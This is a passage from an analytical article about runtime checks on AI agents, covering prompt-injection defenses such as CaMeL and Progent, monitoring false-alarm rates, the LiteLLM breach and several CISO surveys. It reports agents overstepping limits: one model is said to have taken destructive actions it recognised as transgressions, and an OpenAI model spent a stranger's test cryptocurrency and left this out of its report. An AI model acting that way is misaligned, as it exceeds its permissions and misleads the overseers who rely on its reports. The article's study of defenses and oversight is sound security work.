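3. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and attaches labels to every piece of data. The labels record where the data came from and who may see it. The summary keeps the label of the bug report, because the one came from the other.
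4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the policy. The policy might allow email only to addresses from the developer or the staff directory, and only if the recipient may see the contents. If an address came from the bug report, the software refuses to send the email or asks the developer.

The labels let CaMeL block forbidden combinations of permitted actions, such as reading a secret and then emailing it. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a guarantee that its policies held, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. This is a much better tradeoff than the detector's. CaMeL also passed nearly three times as much text in and out of the models, which adds expense and delay.

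The guarantee covers only what the policies cover. The planted text could still make the reading model write a false summary, which Dana would then receive. CaMeL also fits some work badly, including coding, where an agent is useful mostly because it can follow what it finds. An agent looking for the euro bug doesn't know which file to open until it has read its search results, so the planning model can't write the whole program at the start. If the planning model reads those results and plans again, outside text can influence the plan, which weakens the protection.

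*Progent* (Shi, He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks its tool calls, so it is closer to what Vero describes. It provides a small language for writing rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on the inputs. A rule for a banking agent might allow payments only to people the customer has paid before. Ordinary software compares the agent's tool calls with the rules and runs only those the rules permit. When a call is refused, the software can stop the task, ask the user, or send the agent an explanation so that it can try a permitted approach. The rules can also change during a task, for instance to add a payee the user has just approved.

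The first version of the paper reported that Progent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%, and a revised version reported zero, with little loss of usefulness. This excellent result supports the basic idea behind products like Vero's, that fixed checks on tool calls can stop an agent that an attacker has already misled. But with only a few hundred cases, the true rate could still be as high as about half a percent. The benchmark also has a short, known list of tools and a clear user request for each task, whereas a company has hundreds of tools, some of them recently changed, and vague requests like "sort out the payments thing".

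All these scores depend on the underlying model, so comparing percentages from different papers is not a reliable way to rank the defenses. The models have also improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports the best result up to then on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. As models get better at ignoring planted text, a separate check will have fewer attacks left to stop, and its main use may be stopping agents that overstep without being attacked. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic's study of the model's internal workings indicates that it represented those actions as transgressions while taking them.

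### Turning written policies into rules

Progent's strong results depend on someone writing the right rules. Vero promises to do much of this for its customers, so how well it translates their requirements into rules matters at least as much as how well it checks agents' actions against them.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested both in *AgentSpec*. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, such as the agent being about to run a command, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping or asking the user. The system prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in more than 90% of cases, and the checks took only milliseconds. The researchers then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules, which identified about 87% of the risky code. For agents that control household robots, o1's rules caught about 71% of the hazards, and about 96% of their alarms were correct.

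A model can write useful rules, but on the robot tasks the rules failed to stop nearly three in ten hazards. These rules addressed known dangers, while a company's policy is usually vaguer. However, o1 was already an old model by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

*ShieldAgent*, by Chen, Kang and Li (2025), starts from written policy documents, as Vero does. A model extracts requirements from a document and rewrites them as logical statements that software can check. The system groups these statements by the kind of action they concern. When an agent proposes to delete a record, for example, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about deletion, gathers the facts they depend on, and determines whether the action complies. It caught 90.1% of violations in a set of about 3,000 examples from web agents, which is encouraging for translating policies into rules automatically, though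 it still missed about one violation in ten.

Errors in translating a policy into rules compound with errors in enforcing those rules. If the rules capture 87% of what a policy forbids, and the software catches 95% of what the rules forbid, the company stops about 83% of violations. A test that only checks enforcement of the rules would show 95%. A buyer should therefore ask for results measured against the policy's intended meaning, which requires people who understand the policy to label the examples by hand.

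### Why rare violations make false alarms expensive

Researchers deliberately include many forbidden actions in test sets. Nearly everything an agent does in a company is permitted, so the same error rate has different implications there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 20 of those actions break the rules. A checker blocks 90% of forbidden actions and 1% of permitted ones. Each day it blocks 18 forbidden actions, misses 2, and blocks about 10,000 permitted ones, so only about one block in 557 is correct.

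The share of blocks that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of actions that break the rules, *c* is the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. When *p* is tiny, this share depends mainly on *f*. The table keeps the catch rate at 90% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Permitted actions blocked each day | Share of blocks that are correct |
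|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 15% |
| 0.001% | About 10 | 64% |

For half of its blocks to be correct, the checker could wrongly block only about one in every 55,000 permitted actions. A product with "99% accuracy", which makes one mistake in every 100 actions, would fall far short of that.

Even a low rate of false alarms can interrupt developers often. If a task takes 50 tool calls and each permitted call has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 39% of tasks will hit at least one. At 0.1%, about 5% will. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. A fixed rule that wrongly blocks a command will block it every time, but one correction fixes all of those errors. An AI judge's mistakes are more scattered and probably harder to correct.

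Suppose, though, that reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% also lowers the catch rate from 90% to 70%. The checker now stops 14 forbidden actions instead of 18, but it wrongly blocks about 9,900 fewer permitted ones. Most companies would happily accept this if the four extra misses were agents reading old code, but not if one of them leaked the live payment key. A sensible company would therefore set a strict check around its few most dangerous actions and a much looser one everywhere else.

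Another option is to check in stages: a filter that uses little compute selects suspicious actions, and a more careful check examines only those. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic used this method to search its records for cases in which its models had gained access to outsiders' systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and no others as serious.

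That is one incident for every 2.3 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. The first stage looked for internet access, which is mostly harmless, so the 9.2 million transcripts weren't false alarms in the usual sense. But they show how much material a search for rare events can produce. Staged checking is also easier after the event than during it, because an agent's developer won't wait while a second model closely examines every hundredth file.

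The same investigation shows how misses stay hidden. Anthropic's earlier scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which included a fourth. Anthropic found that incident only because it was gathering records to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Developers complain about false alarms, but misses usually go unreported, so a company that judges its software by complaints will tend to make it too lax.

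A company can also make each false alarm less disruptive. Anthropic's Fable models have filters that block risky requests about cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Pogorelec reports about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before, which matters because fewer blocks could also mean that the filters miss more risky requests. These filters judge the subject of a request, not whether it follows an employer's rules, but a fallback would suit those rules well too. Software that stops an agent from reading the live payment key could give it the test key instead, so that the task can continue.

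### From the laboratory to a company

Even careful benchmarks do not show how often a company's own agents would break its rules, which is what a buyer most wants to know. AgentDojo measures what happens once an attacker has planted instructions, and Siren measures what happens once a shortcut is available. Neither measures how often a real company faces these situations, and without that number nobody can work out how much harm a check would prevent.

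Benchmarks also test a fixed list of attacks, while a real attacker can rewrite a message that fails and try again. Their scores are therefore likely to overstate how well a defense works if it depends on recognizing suspicious text. Designs like CaMeL and Progent should be less affected, since rewording the message doesn't change whether a payment to a stranger is allowed.

Every tool call in a laboratory test passes through the check, but in a company some agents run where the check can't reach them. A product that covers 60% of agents' activity and catches 90% of the violations there would catch about 54% of all violations, if they were spread evenly. They may well not be, because undiscovered agents probably also have the least careful settings.

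The benchmarks also leave out how people respond to a check. A task that fails in AgentDojo only counts as a failure, but developers at work find ways around a check or win exceptions to it, so one that looks good in the first week can be much weaker by the third month. Benchmarks also come with an answer for every case, while in a company somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, and a security team and a development team may disagree in good faith about whether an agent needed to read a file.

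AgentDojo's 97 tasks are too few to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 permitted actions without a single false alarm. A busy company's agents can take that many permitted actions in a day.

For this reason, the most informative test of Vero's product would be a trial at a customer. The software could first monitor agents without blocking them, while people check random samples of the actions it would have stopped and the actions it would have allowed. Staff could also plant 100 or so forbidden actions, using harmless copies of keys. If the software caught 90 out of 100, the true catch rate for actions of that kind would probably lie between about 83% and 95%. The customer could then switch blocking on for some teams and not others, and compare how much work each group finishes. This trial would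 not be difficult to run, and Vero is well placed to ask one of the several Fortune 500 companies that use its product.

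## What recent security incidents show

Stanciuc cites the October 2026 hack of LiteLLM to support the case for Vero's product. She writes that the software can stop a coding agent from reading keys it doesn't need, and likens those keys to the "leaked tokens" behind the hack. LiteLLM had published a detailed post-mortem more than three weeks before her story, so this is one of the few claims about Vero's product that an outsider can check.

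### How the LiteLLM attack worked

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway between a company's software and the AI models it uses. Programs send the gateway requests in one format, and it passes them to any of more than 100 model services. It also stores the company's keys for those services, so one break-in can expose all of them. About a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM, according to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), which uses data from the cloud security company Wiz.

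*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's final account, traces the attack to 27 May 2026, when a configuration file was mistakenly added to a public code repository. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system that ran coding agents and let them open pull requests. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the public version and marked the exposed keys for revocation, which makes a key stop working. But nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

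On the day of the leak, LiteLLM published a blog post about building an agent to cover 30% of its backlog.

The key stayed live for 136 days before the attacker, whom LiteLLM has not identified, used it to enter the platform on 10 October. The agents there needed a token to open pull requests on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. LiteLLM had given them one that belonged to the owner of its whole GitHub organization and had no limits on what it could do, and the attacker took it. GitHub issues this type of token after the owner passes a two-step login and doesn't require the second step again, even before sensitive changes.

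That evening the attacker uploaded code to LiteLLM's internal repositories to start workflows, automated jobs that GitHub runs when code changes. These jobs sent the attacker the secrets they could reach, including the tokens of two engineers with wide permissions. The attacker deleted the job records minutes later. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* (Zanki, 2026) also dates the jobs to 11 days before the release. Zanki published it for the security company Socket on the same evening as LiteLLM's post-mortem, so the date probably doesn't depend on LiteLLM's account alone.

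The attacker then proposed an ordinary-looking change to LiteLLM's release process, but couldn't get it approved. So on 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protections. After that, the release process fetched its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

Normally, an authorized engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule to let any engineer approve a release that another had started, because it wanted to publish more often for a while. The attacker held two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

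The relaxed rule probably wasn't the decisive mistake because, as Jensen and Wang point out, someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave a less conspicuous trail.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) lists most of the day's events in order. The table also includes the time staff learned of the attack, which comes from Jensen and Wang.

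| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker switches off protections and redirects the release process |
| 11:39 | Malicious version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages |
| 11:46 | Malicious ready-to-run images appear on Docker Hub and GitHub's own registry |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
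| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of it |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the malicious version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images from Docker Hub |

The package was available on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes, and the Docker Hub images for just over two and a half hours. An outsider raised the alarm, and nearly an hour passed before LiteLLM's staff knew. The release went out at 4:40 a.m. Pacific time, and staff had to wake the colleagues who could remove the Docker images.

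The malware ran whenever Python started on an affected computer, even if the program being run didn't use LiteLLM. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, the malware collected cloud logins, passwords saved in browsers, and credentials for AI tools such as Claude and Cursor. On a server running the gateway, it could also take the stored keys for every model service.

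Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads and says the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users. Park is rightly more careful, because downloads include copies fetched by mirror sites and automated build systems, so the number of infected computers is unknown and could be much lower. But within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS logins to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. No affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

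### Where the comparison with Vero came from

Stanciuc's story links the words "leaked tokens" to an earlier article in *The Next Web*, dated 23 October. According to Toolradar's *LiteLLM in the Media*, a list of press coverage, the article blamed GitHub tokens leaked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its headline and traced the keys to LiteLLM's own logs in its opening lines. The article relied on an incident report signed by LiteLLM's chief executive, chief technology officer and director of security. Those signatures match the company's first report, from 21 October, and not the later one, which Jensen and Wang signed.

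In the first report, LiteLLM said it believed the attacker had found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet. It had not yet determined how the attacker first got in. A coding agent could have put the tokens in those logs. If an agent reads a token during a task, the gateway that carries its requests to the model may log a copy. If that happened, Stanciuc's comparison is a good one, because a product that stopped the agent from reading the token, or removed it from the prompt, would have kept it out of the logs.

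But LiteLLM changed its account. In a note added to the first report on the evening of 23 October, it said that some of its beliefs had turned out to be inaccurate or incomplete and that it was keeping the text only as a record. In Jensen and Wang's narrative, which does not involve Claude Code or the gateway's logs, the owner's token came from the agent platform and the engineers' tokens from the workflows.

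So the comparison seems to rest on an explanation that LiteLLM had corrected 26 days earlier. Stanciuc makes the comparison in her own words and doesn't attribute it to Vero, so it would be unfair to hold it against the company.

The comparison would teach a buyer the wrong lesson, although one could loosely defend it because a powerful token was within reach of coding agents. The agents existed to open pull requests, so they needed a GitHub token, and LiteLLM's mistake was to give them the owner's. A rule against reading unneeded keys could easily have allowed this one. An intruder got in with a valid key, and no agent misbehaved, as far as Jensen and Wang report.

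The discarded explanation was plausible, because keys do leak through logs. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug in how its gateway logged the results of guardrails, the checks that customers can run on requests to models. Some guardrails could cause keys to appear in logs in plain text. Runtime enforcement products read the same kind of requests, so they could pose a similar risk.

### What would have stopped the attack

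Revoking the master key in May would have taken minutes and closed this route. LiteLLM's staff knew they had to do it. The easiest safeguard against such a lapse is to have a second person try the old key the next day to confirm that it no longer works.

A narrower token would have limited the damage even with the master key still live. LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the agents and let it open pull requests only in the repositories they worked on. That account could not have switched off the protections on releases. The attacker might still have used it to steal the engineers' tokens, because the theft relied on uploading code that ran in workflows, and an agent usually has to upload code before it can open a pull request. LiteLLM could also have withheld GitHub's separate permission for changing workflow files. That would have made the theft much harder, though an attacker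 could still have tampered with code that an existing workflow runs.

Vero's approach is more useful for keeping an inventory of agents and their access. An experimental platform is the sort of system that security teams lose track of. Discovery software could have warned LiteLLM months before the attack if it had found the platform and recognized that its token belonged to the organization's owner. To do this, Vero's product would have to cover agent platforms that customers run themselves, and check what a token permits as well as where it is.

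LiteLLM's staff found the leaked master key almost at once, but it stayed live. Tessler's complaint about dashboards that leave the work to security teams fits this case rather well. If LiteLLM had had a policy that agents may not hold an owner's token, and software had enforced it by rejecting such tokens automatically, the attacker could have entered the platform and found something much less useful. This is a better argument for Vero than the one about unneeded keys, because LiteLLM knew about the problem but didn't fix it.

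The case that runtime enforcement would have stopped the attack is weaker, because it checks what agents do and the attacker may never have used one. Jensen and Wang write that the attacker "extracted" the token, but their account doesn't explain how. If the attacker told one of the platform's agents to print it, a check on the agent's commands could have blocked that, but there was no agent action to check if the attacker read it from a settings page. Even a successful block might not have lasted, since a person with the master key may well have been able to change the platform's settings.

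Once the attacker had the owner's token, most other protections were also at risk. LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after an earlier attack in March 2026, partly by digitally signing its Docker images so that users could check where they came from. In October, the official process built and signed the attacker's code. The signature was genuine, but users could not tell from it whether the code was safe. Controls that Vero sets up inside a customer's GitHub account would have the same weakness, because an owner can switch off a repository's settings no matter who chose them.

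An alert about the disabled protections might have stopped the attack, because the attacker finished changing the release process about half an hour before the malicious version appeared. But it was the middle of the night for LiteLLM's staff, so the alert would have had to wake someone or automatically block releases until a person had checked.

LiteLLM's users could have protected themselves with a rule against installing any package version less than a day old, since PyPI blocked the release within two hours. Specifying an exact older version would have worked too. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

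Runtime enforcement could usefully apply a waiting rule to coding agents, which often install packages as part of a task. The rule would have to take effect before installation. Once installed, the malware ran whenever Python started and needed no tool call, so software that watched only the agent's later actions would have missed it. A developer or build system that installed the package without an agent would need the same rule in another form.

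### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a stronger argument for policing AI tools. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a Futurism report in November 2026.

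Ori Segal, a security executive, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element in the theft was the use of one of Binance's own AI tools. The other steps needed no AI. In his view, the theft was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did.

Segal's reading is persuasive on the general danger. When a company connects an AI tool to its internal systems, an intruder who breaks in can use the tool too. The intruder may not need to learn how those systems work if the tool can already operate them, and the tool's requests may look like ordinary business.

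It is harder to say how much software like Vero's would have helped. If the attackers made the tool do something unusual, such as fetch a key to a customer wallet, a fixed rule could have blocked it. But if they used the tool to gather information that employees requested every day, the same rule would probably have allowed each request. Giving the tool narrower access would have helped in both cases, but would have made it somewhat less useful.

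Attackers who staged fake job interviews for months would probably not have given up after one refusal, and they may have had another way in. A good check on the AI tool might have prevented the whole $6.3 billion loss, or only delayed it by a week, so the loss can't be confidently attributed to a failure to police the tool.

### An agent that overstepped without an attacker

SecurityWeek described a case in which an OpenAI model spent a stranger's test cryptocurrency, with no intruder involved. Developers use such currency to try out software, and it normally has no market value. The direct loss was therefore probably close to nothing, but the same steps with a live wallet would have cost someone real money.

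The measures that would have protected LiteLLM would help much less here. A company cannot revoke or narrow a key that belongs to a stranger. An inventory would list the agent and the credentials the company gave it, but not one it picked up during a task. Least privilege still helps somewhat, because an agent without network access can't spend anyone's money, but many coding tasks need the network.

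A runtime check suits this problem much better. A rule allowing payments only from the wallet assigned to the task would have blocked the transaction, regardless of why the model attempted it. The check would have to recognize the payment even if the agent made it through its own script. A separate record of the agent's actions would also have shown the payment that the model left out of its report.

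Of the three incidents, this one is the closest to what Vero says its product prevents, and it did the least damage. It still matters because Anthropic's laboratory tests produced similar shortcuts, so the behavior is unlikely to be limited to one model. A company that gives agents live payment credentials is relying on them not to take such shortcuts.

### Why published incidents cannot show how common the problem is

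Three cases in one year don't establish that agents often go wrong at work, because the number of published incidents depends partly on what companies disclose. LiteLLM had little choice but to disclose its malicious release, because strangers had installed it and an outside researcher had already reported it. A company whose agent copies a key into an internal log can replace the key and tell nobody. Laws often require companies to report leaks of personal data, but they don't generally require a report whenever an agent opens the wrong file.

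Companies also can't disclose incidents they don't notice. The LiteLLM attacker deleted records, and the OpenAI model left its spending out of its report. A security product that works also lowers the count, because the actions it blocks rarely make the news. A low number of incidents could therefore mean that agents behave well, that controls work, or that companies are missing incidents.

The size of an incident can take months to emerge. In March 2026, two malicious LiteLLM releases stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes. Around the start of April, the AI recruiting company Mercor became the first victim to confirm publicly that it was affected, according to press coverage listed by Toolradar. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations.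 So the lack of confirmed breaches a few days after the October attack is not very reassuring.

Explanations of incidents also change, but the first one tends to stick. Anyone who compiled a list from the earliest news stories would classify the LiteLLM attack as a coding agent leaking keys, and might never correct it. The label "AI agent incident" is also loose enough to cover all three cases, although an agent overstepped on its own in only one. The researchers who find and publicize attacks often work for security companies, which have a reason to prefer the broader label.

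Even a complete and accurate list of incidents would give only the number of failures. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many companies use agents and how much work the agents do. Ten incidents among 1,000 companies would be a rate of 1%, while ten among a million would be 0.001% and would justify spending less on prevention.

Wiz's scan of LiteLLM gateways is more useful here because we know how many were checked. In research published in September 2026, Shriki reports that 9.6% of 3,074 publicly accessible installations either accepted the default master key or required no key. A stranger could enter any of these roughly 295 gateways, and some of them presumably hold a company's keys for several AI services.

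The figure counts unsafe settings rather than break-ins, and it covers only gateways that Wiz could reach from the public internet. Careful companies tend to keep such systems on private networks, so the share among all LiteLLM installations is probably lower. Some of the open gateways may be abandoned tests with nothing valuable inside. Wiz has a commercial interest in the result because it sells products that find this kind of problem, though a competitor could repeat the count fairly easily.

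Amazon reported in November 2026 that attackers' AI agents had spent a month stealing keys from exposed AI applications, including LiteLLM, according to coverage collected by Toolradar. A company can't set policies for attackers' agents, but it can set a proper master key and take its gateway off the public internet. Discovery software could help by finding gateways that the security team didn't know about, while checking the prompts and actions of the company's own agents would not secure an exposed gateway.

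To measure how often agents cause harm at work, researchers would have to follow a fixed group of companies, agree in advance on what counts as an incident, and collect every case, including the embarrassing ones. Few companies would volunteer for that. Insurers may be the first to measure it, because customers have to explain what went wrong to get a claim paid.

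## Surveys of who runs AI security in companies

In coverage of its funding round, Vero relies on a survey about jobs, not a count of incidents. Stanciuc writes that the company is betting few businesses have staffed AI security, and she supports this with figures from the *2026 Security Organizational Design Report*, which IANS and Artico Search published on 20 October. IANS sells security research and advice, and Artico recruits executives, including heads of security.

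IANS and Artico found that 65% of companies with at least $10 billion in annual revenue had a head of AI security. In 18% of these companies it was a dedicated job, and in 47% the person also had another leadership job. The figures seem good for Vero, because someone with two jobs has good reason to want software that does part of the AI security work.

### How much 73 answers can show

According to Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, the full report draws on more than 1,400 CISOs and security staff, but only the 514 CISOs answered the questions about AI. Of these, 249 worked at companies with revenue under $1 billion, 192 at companies with $1 billion to $10 billion, and just 73 at the largest companies, the ones Vero's argument is about.

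The 18% with a dedicated head of AI security is about 13 of the 73 companies. If the 73 were a random sample of all companies that large, the Wilson interval would put the true share between 11% and 28%. The textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share found and *n* is the number of answers, gives a range of 9% to 27%, but it is slightly unreliable for small samples.

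(No whole number of companies out of 73 comes to 65%, since 47 would be 64% and 48 would be 66%. The 65% is probably the other two figures added together after rounding.)

The real uncertainty is larger, because the sample is probably not random. CISOs choose whether to answer, and IANS and Artico can most easily reach those they already deal with. CISOs interested enough in organization charts to answer a survey about them may work at companies with more job titles than usual, which would make the 65% too high. CISOs annoyed at having no help with AI might also be keen to answer, which would make it too low. Surveying more CISOs in the same way would not fix either problem.

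A survey of CISOs also leaves out every company without one. Only 49% of organizations in a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte had a CISO in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. Nearly all very large companies have one, so the omission mostly affects the figures for small companies.

The difference between large and small companies is more reliable. Among companies under $1 billion, about 15 of 249, or 6%, had a dedicated head of AI security. The matching confidence interval, 4% to 10%, doesn't overlap with the one for the largest companies, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

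Both sponsors gain if companies decide they need a head of AI security. Artico could earn a fee for finding one, and IANS could sell advice to whoever gets the job. This may affect which questions they ask and which answers they promote, though it is no reason to think they made up the numbers.

### Corrections to the press accounts

Stanciuc writes in the opening paragraph that the research shows most large companies give AI security to someone who already has another job. The survey's figure is 47%, with an interval from 36% to 58%, so "most" could still be true, but the survey doesn't establish it. The slip probably came from the figure for companies that have a head of AI security, which is about 72%.

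The slip also obscures the fact that 35% of large companies have no head of AI security. Vero might have done better to cite that number, although it doesn't mean that nobody does the work. The CISO or an engineer without a title may handle it.

*Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026), published in *Infosecurity Magazine*, contains a larger error. It reports that 65% of the largest companies have the role, compared with 9% of those with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue and 6% of those below $1 billion. The two smaller figures appear to count only dedicated jobs. Hinton reports that another 38% of companies under $1 billion combine the role with another job, which brings their total to 44%. Comparing 65% with 6% makes the largest companies look 11 times as likely as the smallest to have a head of AI security, when the true ratio in the survey is about 1.5.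 Neither Hinton nor Coker gives the combined share for the middle group.

The "surge" in Coker's headline is also doubtful, because IANS and Artico asked about AI for the first time this year and have no earlier figure to compare. They call the role one of the fastest-emerging because respondents mentioned it more than any other new role, including in write-in answers. Those mentions show that the role is new and that respondents are thinking about it, but they don't measure growth.

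### Whether a shared job is a problem

Companies of Fortune 500 size typically have dedicated heads for security operations, identity management and other established specialties, according to IANS's summary of the 2025 edition. The 18% figure is low by that standard, but AI agents are new, and companies probably took years to appoint heads for the older specialties.

Combining AI security with another job can also make sense. The head of identity management, for example, already decides which accounts and keys people get, and so is well placed to limit what agents can reach. Job titles are also a poor guide to effort, because someone who runs AI security alongside another job may have more engineers working on it than someone who runs it full time.

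It isn't clear which arrangement is better for Vero's sales. An overstretched manager might buy software to save time, or might never find the time to choose it, set it up and deal with developers who want exceptions. A dedicated head could be more likely to buy, but neither Hinton nor Coker reports whether companies with dedicated heads buy more security products.

### Who is accountable for AI

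The survey also included a question about who has primary accountability for AI governance. Governance is broader than security and covers what a company may use AI for, who approves each use, and who answers for the results. The table shows the shares Hinton reports for three executives.

| Annual revenue | CISOs surveyed | CISO accountable | Chief information officer accountable | Chief AI officer or head of AI accountable |
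|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | Not reported |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | Not reported |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | 22% |

At each size, between 15% and 19% of CISOs said that no single executive was accountable. (Coker puts the lower end at 14%, a difference of two or three companies at most.)

The fall in the CISO's share from 26% to 7% is too large to be a fluke. The chief AI officer's lead at the largest companies is much less certain, at 16 companies to 13 (22% and 18% of 73), and three different answers would have produced a tie. These figures all come from CISOs, and a chief information officer at the same company might have answered differently.

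In February, IANS's *CISOs Lead the AI Governance Challenge* (2026) had suggested higher numbers for CISOs, based on polls of IANS's own community. Both findings could be right if CISOs do much of the work while other executives are formally accountable for it. That would be uncomfortable for CISOs. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that they could take the blame for incidents they had no power to prevent.

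This matters for Vero because it pitches its product to CISOs and claims several Fortune 500 companies as users. At companies that large, the CISO will often need another executive to agree on what agents may do. For example, the chief information officer may want coding agents to have access to every repository to speed up work, while the CISO wants to limit them to one. Vero's software can enforce either rule, but someone at the company has to decide which, and at about one company in six nobody clearly has the authority to do so.

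Boards are unlikely to intervene. Only 21% of the largest companies, and 9% of the rest, have fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and such a committee would probably not deal with repository permissions.

### Confidence and controls

IANS and Artico published another study in August 2026. IANS (2026) announced it as showing that organizational readiness, "not more controls", builds confidence in AI, a headline that looks bad for companies that sell controls.

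The details are more favorable to Vero. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* that the firms surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May, asking how risky AI seemed at the time and whether they felt optimistic about managing AI risk over the next 24 months. CISOs with mature AI security programs rated the current risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature ones. Optimism varied with factors other than program maturity.

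| What the CISO reported | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| It is clear who owns AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

So the phrase "not more controls" applies only to confidence about the future. IANS's own article, *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026), has a fairer title, but "reduce risk" overstates the result because the study measured what CISOs thought of their risk. A CISO who has spent two years building a security program has an obvious reason to call it mature and to feel safer.

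The second set of results has a similar weakness. The same person judged the company's leaders, its staffing and its future, so a cheerful CISO may rate all three highly. The causation could also be reversed, if executives give budgets to CISOs who seem confident. The groups may be small too. Lagonsin doesn't give their sizes, but if a third of the 113 were pessimists, the 9% of them with full teams would be three or four people.

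Steve Martano, a partner at Artico, says in the same article that most data on AI risk reflects the views of companies selling products, while this study reflects the views of the people who buy them. That is a real advantage, but IANS and Artico are sellers too. An advisory firm and a recruiter can help with roughly these things: leadership, clear responsibilities and full teams. A company that sold controls would probably have put the 3.7 and 7.8 figures in its headline.

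Results were more favorable to controls in a survey with a different sponsor. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 302 CISOs in March 2026 with the research company GLG, and those with seven or more AI security controls reported a meaningful effect on threats. These CISOs had paid for the controls, so they may be inclined to rate them favorably.

### What readiness means for Vero

Vero could accept the August findings and still claim that its product helps. Tessler pitches it as a way to cut manual work, and Chaturvedi reports that it also coordinates fixes. If CISOs are pessimistic because their teams are short-staffed, a product that saves those teams a lot of work might improve readiness as well as add controls.

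This is a good reply if the software saves more work than it creates. Someone still has to write the policies, look into blocked actions, and decide on exceptions. Neither Stanciuc nor Chaturvedi reports how many hours a customer saved. A customer could measure this fairly easily by logging the time its team spends on AI controls for a month before and a month after installing the product.

IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of companies had a dedicated AI policy, but fewer had built the technical controls to enforce it. Vero sells a way to turn such policies into controls. The same data showed that 74% of AI environments pull in data from outside sources, any of which could carry planted instructions.

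Optimism was also associated with senior leaders understanding AI risk and with clear ownership of AI governance, but software can't supply either. If a company's policy is vague because two executives disagree about it, automating the policy will apply the same vague rules across many systems.

IANS's page also carries a warning to buyers from Jake Williams, one of its expert advisers, who thinks the market is changing so fast that the right tool in 18 months will probably look like nothing now on sale. If he is right, CISOs should avoid long contracts with any startup in this field and make sure their company can take its written policies to another vendor. Vero would presumably answer that its product changes along with the market.

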